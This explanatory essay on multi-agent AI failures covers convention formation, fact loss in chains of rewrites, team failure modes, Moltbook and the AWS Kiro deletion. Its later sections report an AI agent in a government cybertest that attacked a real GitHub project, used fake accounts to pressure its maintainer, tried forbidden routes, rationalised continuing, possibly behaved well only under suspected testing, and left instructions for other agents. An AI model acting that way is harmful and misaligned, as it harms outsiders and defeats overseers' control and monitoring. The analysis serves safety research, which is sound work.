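The 30 copies of R1 in the fund simulation each made one decision and never communicated. Organisations are starting to use language models as agents that exchange messages, divide up work and check each other's results. Like people working in groups, these agents can pick up habits, garble messages and misunderstand one another. A failure is new only if people in the same position would have avoided it.

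### How a group agrees on a name

A convention is a habit that works because everyone shares it, such as driving on the left. Researchers study how conventions arise with the naming game, in which players have to agree on a name and nobody tells them which one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play it, all copies of one language model. A turn goes as follows:

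1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives a list of ten letters in random order and a record of its own last five turns.
3. Each agent picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both records and picks another pair.

The instructions did not mention a group, and an agent earned points only for matching its current partner. In most early turns, the partners did not match. But an agent that had matched on a letter tended to use it again with its next partner, so a letter that was slightly ahead spread further. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by round 15. Groups of 200 agreed about as fast.

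Centola and Baronchelli found in 2015 that groups of people playing the naming game also settle on a shared name without central direction.

### A bias that appears only with experience

Some letters won far more often than others, although each would have won about equally often if they were interchangeable. Sometimes the agents preferred one letter from the start, as nearly all of them did with A when they could choose from the whole alphabet. But a group could also favour one letter when its members had no preference at first.

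Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this effect in the model Llama 3.1 using only two letters, Q and M. An agent with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. On the second turn, agents almost always repeated a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not, so the choices were still even. A preference for M appeared on the third turn, among agents that had failed to match twice. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Overall, agents chose M on 56% of third turns, which produced more matches on M and led agents to choose it more often.

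The researchers conclude that developers must test groups of agents for bias as well as single agents. A single agent was enough to reveal this bias, because the percentages describe how one agent responds to a given history, but the tester has to know which histories to try. There are only 16 possible histories with two letters and two past turns, but ten billion with ten letters and five past turns, so running the whole group is the practical way to find such a bias.

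It is unclear whether human groups develop the same kind of bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues think it may be specific to language models but call for tests with people. The effect might be weaker in people because their quirks differ and may partly cancel out. Twenty-four copies of one model all have the same quirk, much as investors who use the same model share its errors.

### How many agents it takes to change a convention

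The researchers next took groups that had settled on one letter and introduced agents that always played the other. In human groups, Centola and colleagues (2018) had found that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. The share needed varied widely among language models. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker letter. With Llama 2, it could take 16 agents out of 24 (67%). Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

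Groups of people and groups of agents both have a tipping point, but a developer can't use the human threshold to judge how easily an attacker could change the agents' conventions. The agents' threshold depends on the model and on which convention the group holds. It may also change when a company upgrades to the next version of the model.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agreement was spontaneous. They point out that after a match, the experiment's software narrows an agent's options to the letter that matched, which makes further matches likely. The models may also have learned such games from their training data. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that all the players would end up with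 the same choice.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they questioned assumed it had a single opponent. They also argue that an agent that always kept its first successful letter would prevent the group from agreeing, because different pairs succeed with different letters. And a model reciting a known result would not abandon an established letter just because a few others kept playing another.

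The reply is convincing about the bias, since a rule that treats all letters alike cannot explain why the group settles on M rather than Q. The critics have a stronger case about the agreement, which the naming game is designed to make possible. Whether the agents learned to match each other from research papers matters less to a company that runs them, because the group converges either way.

### Two conventions on one road

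Conventions can cause trouble when agents follow different ones. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated cars on a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind them. One model described the scene in words, and two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian rules, chose the cars' moves. Drivers must pull over to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian ones. If one car goes right and the other left, they block the road.

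The two trained versions blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies of the ordinary GPT-3.5. The experiment never paired two cars trained on the same country's rules, so some of the failures may have come from the extra training rather than the clash between rules. Still, one would expect a high failure rate if each car correctly followed its own country's rule.

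Two human drivers could make the same mistake if one had just arrived from abroad. But people usually learn the local rule, and they can watch the other car and change their minds. A fleet operator could give every car the local rules. The problem is harder when nobody has written down a rule and the agents have no time to agree on one.

Using different models protects investors in a market against one provider's mistake, as Kohli's simulation showed, but it makes things worse when everyone has to do the same thing.

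### Facts lost in retelling

A second experiment by Hammond and colleagues resembles the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. They took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

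The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If each rewrite lost the same proportion, that proportion was about 6%:

96 × 0.943⁸ ≈ 60.

An editor who checked a single rewrite would have found about 90% of the answers still correct and might have approved it. The loss becomes serious only because each model works from the previous model's version, without access to the original.

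The questions measured lost facts, though, and a humorous version for teenagers is bound to leave some out. Omitting a date is less harmful than giving the wrong one, but the overall score does not distinguish between the two. The experiment also did not measure bias, but Hammond and colleagues cite a similar study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in which retelling by language models reinforced gender stereotypes.

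People also lose and distort details when they retell a story, so the mechanism is familiar. The experiment had no human editors for comparison, and it used a model that is now several generations old, so we can't tell from it whether current models lose more detail than people do. Speed is the clearer difference, since software can rewrite an article eight times before a human editor finishes reading it.

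Harmful content can spread faster still if each agent passes it to several others. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations by Gu and colleagues (2024) of networks of up to a million agents that exchange text and images. A single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through the whole network, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, reaching a million agents would take 20 steps and reaching two million would take 21. Rumours and computer viruses spread in the same way, but rumours spread more slowly because people have to meet to pass them on.

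### How teams of agents fail

Each agent in a team typically has a role, such as planning, programming or testing. Cemri, Pan and colleagues observe in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) that teams often gain little over single agents on standard tests. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more recent comparison in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at a much lower cost.

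To find out what goes wrong, Cemri and colleagues collected the records of more than 1,600 runs by seven popular systems. Human experts read a sample and drew up a list of 14 failure modes, and a language model then labelled the larger collection. The failures fell into three groups:

| Source of the failure | Share of failures | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating finished steps (16%), not knowing when to stop (12%), departing from the task description (12%) |
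| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%), not asking for clarification (7%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9%), checking too little or not at all (8%), stopping too early (6%) |

Many of these failures can also occur in a single agent, which may repeat a finished step or act against its own reasoning. The failures that most clearly require two agents are withholding information, ignoring what another agent has said and not asking for clarification. Together these make up about a tenth of the total, so most of the teams' failures were not emergent in the strict sense.

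The shares also cover only models from early 2025 and before, and they don't measure how much damage each failure did. Newer work has not yet supplied better figures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures in more detail and allows a failed run to have several causes. But it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and the same misunderstandings may be just as common in teams that succeed.

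Human teams show nearly all of these failures. Cemri and colleagues draw on research into high-reliability organisations such as air traffic control. An agent that guesses when it could have asked a better-informed colleague breaks one of the habits those organisations rely on. People usually notice when they are doing the same job for the third time, but an agent that has lost track of the conversation may keep repeating it until it runs out of money or time.

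Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, look at teams within a single organisation. In one of their examples, an agent in the personnel department takes on a new employee and has to coordinate with agents that set up computer access and pay. They name six ways in which such a team can fail:

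- One agent's error spreads to the others and grows.
- Agents lose or misread messages, or talk in circles.
- Agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
- Agents endorse each other's mistakes when they should be checking them.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another one knows or wants.
- Agents pursue separate goals that add up to a poor result for the organisation.

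Reid and colleagues write that teams of agents produce "entirely new categories of failure" that a single agent cannot have. This is true, but it is a weak test of novelty, since a person working alone cannot have a misunderstanding with a colleague either. Five of the six categories are familiar from human offices. Committees, for instance, are known for talking themselves into bad decisions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes research in which agents debating a question could similarly suppress a correct minority view.

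Among these problems, the failure of similar models on the same input differs most in degree from its human equivalent. Ten copies of a model share almost all their blind spots, while colleagues with the same training share only some. If one copy writes a report and another checks it, the second may miss the first one's errors.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post there. Within days they had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a secret language. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. Meta acquired the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

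The number of registrations is a poor measure of how many independent agents there were. Security researchers at Wiz found an unsecured database showing that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents then registered. The news site 404 Media reported that the security hole also let people post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to distinguish agents' own activity from activity prompted by their owners. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. The result is about 0.16 for gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, and 1.5 for gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by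 people.

By this measure, 15.3% of agents were autonomous, 54.8% were influenced by people and the rest were unclear. The figures cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of nearly 56,000 in the data.

The method probably misses many autonomous agents. Each time an agent wakes, it decides whether to post. If it posts with a fixed probability p, Li's measure approaches √(1 − p) over time. An agent that posts with a probability of one half therefore scores about 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though nobody has prompted it. To count as autonomous, it would have to post more than three times out of four. The method can also count an agent as autonomous when its owner dictates what it writes, because the agent may still post on a regular schedule. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) argues that public data alone can't establish how much of the agents' activity people directed.

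Li's main check on the method used a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach, which required owners to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 88% of the agents posting in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, and infers that agents prompted by people came back first. But elsewhere Li says the autonomous share jumped from 9% before the shutdown to 48% in the days after it because scheduled agents returned before people did. These explanations contradict each other, which weakens the check.

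The evidence about the most famous posts is somewhat better. Li traced six popular themes to their earliest appearance, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Crustafarianism and the talk of machine consciousness both started with agents that posted at irregular intervals. The phrase "my human" came from the site's instructions to agents. Hostile manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the shutdown, which Li also takes as a sign of human direction. That is less persuasive, because "my human" also fell, by about three quarters.

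The clearest case of disruption came from people running scripts. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the main data set and posted almost all of theirs on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Spammers have flooded human forums in the same way for decades.

Some patterns did resemble those of human communities. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and found that a few attracted most of the attention and that interest faded with time, as on human sites. Attention was even more uneven than among people. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which a tenth of the posts received nearly 97% of the upvotes. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they adopted and enforced each community's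 norms. This is the closest parallel to the naming game outside a laboratory, although owners' instructions could account for some of this behaviour.

The agents differed most from people in how they conversed. In Li's data, only about 1% of the links between agents were mutual, compared with 20–30% in human networks, and 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the whole site was a thin imitation of human behaviour online. Because exchanges were so short, Moltbook is a poor place to look for errors that build up over many retellings. About a third of messages repeated popular templates, but so many agents shared an owner that a repeated message need not have spread from one agent to another.

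## AI agents acting on shared software

Companies let AI agents change software that other people depend on. One bad decision by such an agent can interrupt a service or put strangers' computers at risk, whereas an agent that posts nonsense on Moltbook does little damage. In two incidents, one at Amazon and one at a British government institute, an agent did something nobody had asked for. Observers disagree about whether to blame the agent or the people who set it up.

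### Kiro and Amazon's cost tool

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing Amazon employees, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that AWS's own coding agent, Kiro, caused it. Engineers had let Kiro fix a problem, and Kiro's solution was to delete the environment (the running system and its settings) and rebuild it. The interruption was far smaller than AWS's outage of October 2025.

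Amazon replied that the cause was a mistake in its access settings, not the AI. The engineer's role had wider permissions than intended. Kiro normally requests authorisation before it acts, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The newspaper's sources said that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that the change went ahead without the second person's approval that would normally be required. Amazon later made peer review compulsory for access to live systems, so it evidently thought a check had been missing.

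The two accounts of the December event are compatible, because the newspaper describes the deletion that caused the interruption and Amazon describes the wide permissions that allowed it. Either narrower permissions or a more cautious repair would have prevented the interruption. Both sides had reasons for their emphasis, since Amazon sells Kiro and the employees, who spoke anonymously, were critical of how the company was using AI. Amazon's reply did not include a step-by-step account like the one it published for the October outage, so outsiders can't check what Kiro was asked to do.

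Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake. In February 2017, an AWS engineer mistyped a command and removed far more servers than intended, which disrupted the company's storage service for about four hours. But Amazon doesn't address how often people and agents would each make such a mistake. Nobody has published the real rates, but suppose a company carries out 1,000 repairs a year with permissions that are too wide. If engineers wrongly deleted a live system in one repair out of 10,000, it would happen once in ten years, while an agent that did so in one out of 500 would do it twice a year with the same access settings.

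At Cloudflare, the faulty file crashed the surrounding software before the bot detector could use it. If the employees' account is right, Kiro chose a harmful way to carry out a reasonable request, so the AI component failed as well as the access settings. The mechanism was still the same as in 2017.

### A test that reached real people

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new AI models can do, including whether they can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks so that they could measure the models' full capabilities.

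In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 attempts at the task, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports the Claude Mythos 5 result.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and mistook a stranger's project there for part of the exercise. It then submitted malicious code to the project. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent used fake accounts to insist that the code was safe and to press the maintainer,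 who decides which changes go into the project. The maintainer refused, and the agent kept trying until the run reached its length limit.

AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admits that harm was sometimes avoided only narrowly and because people were watchful. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only on an isolated system. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an AI-generated summary, credits a student at the University of Texas at Dallas with exposing the attempt, but wrongly names a British government lab as the AI's developer. AISI noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It stopped all the runs within an hour.

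The test was also faulty. In some runs, the instructions barred agents from the part of the network they needed for the intended solution, so the task looked impossible without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But the faulty instructions can't explain all the overstepping, because it also happened in runs where agents had the instructions they needed. The testers had not told the agents to leave strangers alone, because they had not thought it necessary with models trained to behave well.

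### What the replays found

A model working on a long task can't keep all its earlier work in context, so it periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (AISI, October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues used these summaries to replay the incident. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and added as many as 16 facts, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it about the situation.

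When given about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when given all 16, it still continued the attack or prepared further steps in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with a direct instruction not to attack, the number fell to three of 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison kept attacking in some replays even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and did depended on the question. It was clear in only three models when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

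Anthropic ran its own replays and found that information about real people affected the model's behavior much more before the attack than during it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0–13% for three other models. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), adding a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before the attack cut the 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers added proof that the developers were real.

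AISI's replays started after the model had chosen its plan, when it was about to act on it. This probably explains why 16 facts had little effect there, while Anthropic's earlier warning had a large effect.

Anthropic calls the effect "momentum". The model records an assumption in its notes, later treats the notes as established fact, takes another step and records that too. The repeatedly rewritten news articles lost their facts in a similar way. But the notes are only part of the explanation. The original summary described real people with words such as "persona", and Mythos 5 still attacked when Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral terms in all their replays.

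When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it pointed out that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. About one answer in eight treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on.

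They call this "motivated reasoning". Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes, so a lack of ability can't be the reason. It is harder to establish whether the model had anything like a motive, because the evidence consists of its own written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour. AISI also lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

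### Did newer models improve?

AISI tested whether the incident was a fluke by building 100 simulated security tasks in which a model could attack an outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
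| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. The tests can't separate the two explanations, because a model that is cautious only when it suspects a test would score the same as one that is always cautious.

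Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. GPT-5.5 also made none, but it usually held back because of practical obstacles rather than because an attack would be wrong, so it might have attacked if that had been easier.

Among the three OpenAI models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But in 89% of its runs, Astra correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently towards people it took to be real. AISI replies that the attacks were outside the task, and that believing it is in a simulation does not excuse a model, because in the July incident that belief was false.

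### The XZ Utils attack

People had used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer before. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had for years maintained XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression programs included in most versions of Linux. In late 2021, an account named Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes. In 2022, other accounts with almost no history elsewhere complained that the project was moving too slowly and urged Collin to share control. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions and, in February 2024, released one with a hidden way into computers that used it.

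Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and disclosed the attack on 29 March 2024, before the code had spread to the stable versions of Linux that most servers use. Nobody has publicly established who ran the accounts.

Both attacks exploited the fact that a maintainer usually can't tell who is behind an account. Several accounts that agree look like several independent opinions, even if one person or one agent runs them all. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur, described the general problem of one participant in a computer network pretending to be many. After the XZ attack, two open-source foundations warned other projects to watch for the same kind of pressure, so the danger was well known by July 2026.

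Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust before adding the malicious code. The agent in AISI's test had no such record of honest work and ran its whole campaign in three days, from 25 to 28 July, which made it easier to catch. When an attempt fails, an agent's operator loses a few days of computing instead of years of skilled work. This suggests that attempts could become much more common, although the comparison doesn't show that agents are better at them.

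They also differed in intent. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account wanted access to other people's computers. AISI wanted an attack on its own simulated network, but no person wanted one on the maintainer's project. The agent had no separate aim either, and Anthropic found that it stayed focused on the assigned task throughout. Investigators looking for someone with a motive would therefore find only a research team trying to measure a model's abilities. Investigators have the same difficulty finding someone with a motive when pricing programs learn to collude.

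### One bad component or a failure of the system?

Emergent failures in the strict sense come from the interaction of parts that each work as intended, and Mythos 5 did not. AISI reproduced the attack with one model and a simulated internet, much as a test of Knight Capital's eighth server alone would have revealed that server's fault. On this evidence, the attempted attack on the GitHub project came mainly from the misbehavior of one component.

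The fault would still have been easy to miss. If a tester had only asked Mythos 5 whether it was right to attack a stranger's project, the model would often have given a good answer. The fault appeared when the model had been working on a hard task for a long time and had its own notes to build on. As with the letter bias in the naming game, a tester can find the problem in a single agent, but only by giving it the right history.

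Others put more weight on the test setup. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, said AISI itself had accidentally attacked other organisations with the safety filters off. AISI accepts part of this criticism. Without open internet access, the agent could not have reached the maintainer. Live monitoring might also have stopped it sooner. AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access in a test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works.

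According to Kumari, Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its generally available models would have flagged the behaviour. But Järviniemi and colleagues point to a weakness in another of the company's defences, the monitor that reviews its models' records afterwards. Anthropic concluded that this monitor would probably have missed the misconduct in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate. Bad reasoning in one component can therefore disable the component meant to check it.

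A separate incident involved more interaction between systems. Kumari reports that, during another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Security scanners installed the package to check it, as they routinely do with new software, and this gave the model access to a real security company's database.

AISI's July test also included one event that depended on several agents. An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents used them. AISI had set up the runs as separate attempts, but the agents could share information through the open internet, much like the hidden channels between components that Kopetz and colleagues warn about. People have long left each other messages in public places, so the channel is not new. But the ten runs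 with unsanctioned actions may not be independent, and AISI could not have found this link by testing one agent at a time in a sealed simulation.

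## How the cases compare, and the arguments for and against novelty

The attack on the GitHub project began with one misbehaving agent, whereas the flash crash required no faulty part. The table pairs each of the eight cases with the earlier failure with the most similar causal steps.

| Case | Mechanism | Nearest earlier failure | What AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Each driver brakes harder than the one ahead; a shortcut attracts too many drivers | Jams behind human drivers; Braess's example of 1968 | Little: cruise control alters gaps and delays, and apps spread news of shortcuts |
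| Computer networks | Delay causes repeated requests, which cause more delay | Congestion collapse of 1986 | Nothing at AWS; at Cloudflare, an AI model's file set off the crash |
| Flash crash of 2010 | Selling uses up the bids, so the next sale moves the price further | Brief futures crash of 22 October 1987 | Nothing: the programs followed fixed rules |
| Robotaxi fleets | Many cars stop for one reason, and their requests swamp the helpers | Overloaded telephone exchanges | Hundreds of cars followed one rule and relied on one small group |
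| Pricing and trading programs | Fear of retaliation, or learned caution, stops sellers from competing | Tacit collusion among petrol stations; hotel and airline software that overpriced | Programs learn it without messages or intent |
| Investors who share models | Investors leave or sell because others do | Bank runs; the hedge-fund losses of August 2007 | Perhaps a higher correlation, which nobody has measured in a real market |
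| Groups of language-model agents | Habits and errors spread from one agent to the next | Human conventions, rumours and bad committee decisions | Copies share their quirks, and messages travel faster |
| Agents acting on shared software | An agent takes a harmful route to an assigned goal | AWS's mistyped command of 2017; the XZ Utils attack | No person intended the harm, and an attempt takes days instead of years |

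Every mechanism in the table has a close precedent, so no case clearly passes the test of mechanism, although two nearly do. One is the trading programs, which became too cautious after runs of bad luck, whereas the hotel and airline software overpriced because it estimated demand wrongly. The other is the agent that came to treat its own notes as fact. The XZ Utils attack is a precedent for the fake accounts on GitHub, but not for this error. The error still has precedents elsewhere, since the operators at Three Mile Island also acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor, and the traffic-smoothing cars near Nashville could get stuck on an outdated speed reading.

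More cases have a claim to novelty under the test of conditions, especially the robotaxi fleets and the fast-moving agents. But the flash crash has an equally good claim, and its programs did not learn. Speed and uniformity come with any kind of automation, so one has to show that an AI system did something a simpler program would not have done, not just that it acted faster than people could.

### Hammond and colleagues' case for new risks

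*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, makes the fullest argument for novelty and distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when the two cars pulled over to opposite sides in front of the ambulance. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in Braess's example, where each driver gains by taking the shortcut but doing so leaves them all worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, as the pricing programs did.

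Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: agents know different things, so they misjudge or deceive one another.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training or competition favours agents with harmful habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another in a feedback loop.
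- Commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would benefit both sides.
- Emergent agency: harmless systems combine into a group with goals or abilities that none of them has alone.
- Multi-agent security: the links between agents give attackers new ways in.

None of the eight cases clearly shows emergent agency, although the AISI runs in which later agents used accounts left by an earlier one come closest. It is easy to invent an example in which one agent collects the names of a company's staff, another writes friendly emails and a third builds web pages. Each task is innocent on its own, but together they can make up a fraud. Human criminals have long divided work in this way among helpers who don't know what it is for.

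Hammond and colleagues claim that these risks are "distinct from those posed by single agents or less advanced technologies". The distinction from single agents is well supported. Two agents that serve their owners faithfully will still clash if their owners' interests conflict, and errors that are rare enough to accept in one agent can compound in a chain of agents. Making each agent safer would not necessarily solve either problem.

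The comparison with less advanced technologies is much weaker. They cite research on the flash crash and on failures that spread between linked networks as evidence that errors compound. They cite Mogul's 2006 catalogue, among other work, as evidence that groups can develop abilities of their own. They also concede that the seven factors are "not specific to AI systems", and argue that AI agents differ from people and companies in ways that lead to different failures and call for different remedies. The case for novelty therefore depends on those differences.

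### Identical copies

A company can train a model once and run millions of copies, all with the same blind spots. A copy can therefore be much worse than an independent checker at catching another copy's mistakes. Suppose each of two workers overlooks 5% of faults. If their oversights are independent, only 0.25% of faults get past both. If the second worker is a copy of the first and overlooks four out of five of the faults the first one missed, 4% get past both, 16 times as many.

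Ordinary software comes in identical copies too. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. A general-purpose AI model is used for a wider range of jobs. The same model may write code, advise investors and screen job applicants, so one weakness can cause errors in kinds of work that used to fail separately.

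Valerie Hafez, an independent researcher quoted in TU Graz's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess A.I. Risks* (2024), says that algorithms "travel well from one context to the next", even when the contexts are very different. Hafez and colleagues studied the formula that graded British school pupils during the pandemic, when 40% received lower marks than they could reasonably have expected. Teachers also misjudge pupils, but they don't all make the same mistake at once, as a shared formula can.

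Copying is a good argument for novelty under the test of conditions, because it makes failures more correlated. But it does not create a new loop, and copies do not always act alike. For example, the 30 copies of R1 split over whether to leave the fund.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

Nobody wrote the rule the pricing programs used to respond to a price cut. In older systems, surprises usually came from how the parts combined. An engineer could read exactly what each seat-reservation program did and still fail to foresee the deadlock. With a learned component, the engineer can't read the rule that even one part follows, which is a serious obstacle to the proofs Rushby describes. Proving that A and B together guarantee P requires a statement of what A does, and nobody has a complete one for a language model.

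People have no specification either, and they have always been part of traffic and markets. But human habits change slowly, so ten years' experience of how drivers behave remains useful, whereas a new version of a model can behave very differently from the last. Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated tasks, and versions of Llama differed widely in how easily a minority could overturn a convention.

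The change from Mythos 5 to 5.1 was an improvement, at least in tests. Still, operators who have learned how their system behaves may have to relearn it after each upgrade. Upgrades to ordinary software also cause surprises, but an engineer can compare the old and new code to see what changed.

### Components that work around safeguards

An electric current doesn't try another route because a fuse has blown, but an agent that meets a barrier may. This matters for calculations of how reliable a barrier is. Suppose one stops 999 attempts out of 1,000. Someone who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of getting through. An agent that makes 5,000 independent attempts succeeds with a probability of

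1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%,

and an agent that learns from its failures would need fewer.

People have always worked around rules, as Sarao did with a program that moved his sell orders to keep them from being filled. An AI agent in a company resembles an employee who has access to important systems and cuts corners to meet a target. Employers and courts deter such people partly by threatening to dismiss or punish them, but there is no obvious equivalent threat for an agent.

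Almost all the evidence for this difference in the eight cases comes from AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 often tried a forbidden route when the task looked impossible. The pricing programs adapted to each other, but there was no safeguard for them to get around. The robotaxis followed their confirmation rule even when it left them blocking a junction.

### Instructions in ordinary language

Engineers try to keep a computer's instructions separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as text, so a sentence in an email or on a web page can act as an instruction. Engineers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants such a sentence. This can also happen without an attacker. One statement about undercutting lowered the prices GPT-4 charged, and agents in AISI's test followed directions that another agent had left on GitHub.

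Both halves of the problem have precedents. Attackers have long slipped commands into ordinary programs by typing them into forms meant for names and addresses. Before there were computers, chain letters persuaded people to copy a text and pass it on. But a language-model agent responds to persuasion somewhat as a person does, and it may also have a program's speed and access rights.

In Perrow's terms, this increases interactive complexity. Any text that an agent reads could let one part of the system affect another, so designers can no longer list all the channels between parts. A message that causes its own copying is an old kind of loop, so this difference also fails the test of mechanism, but it has the least complete precedent of the four.

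### Perrow's theory applied to AI

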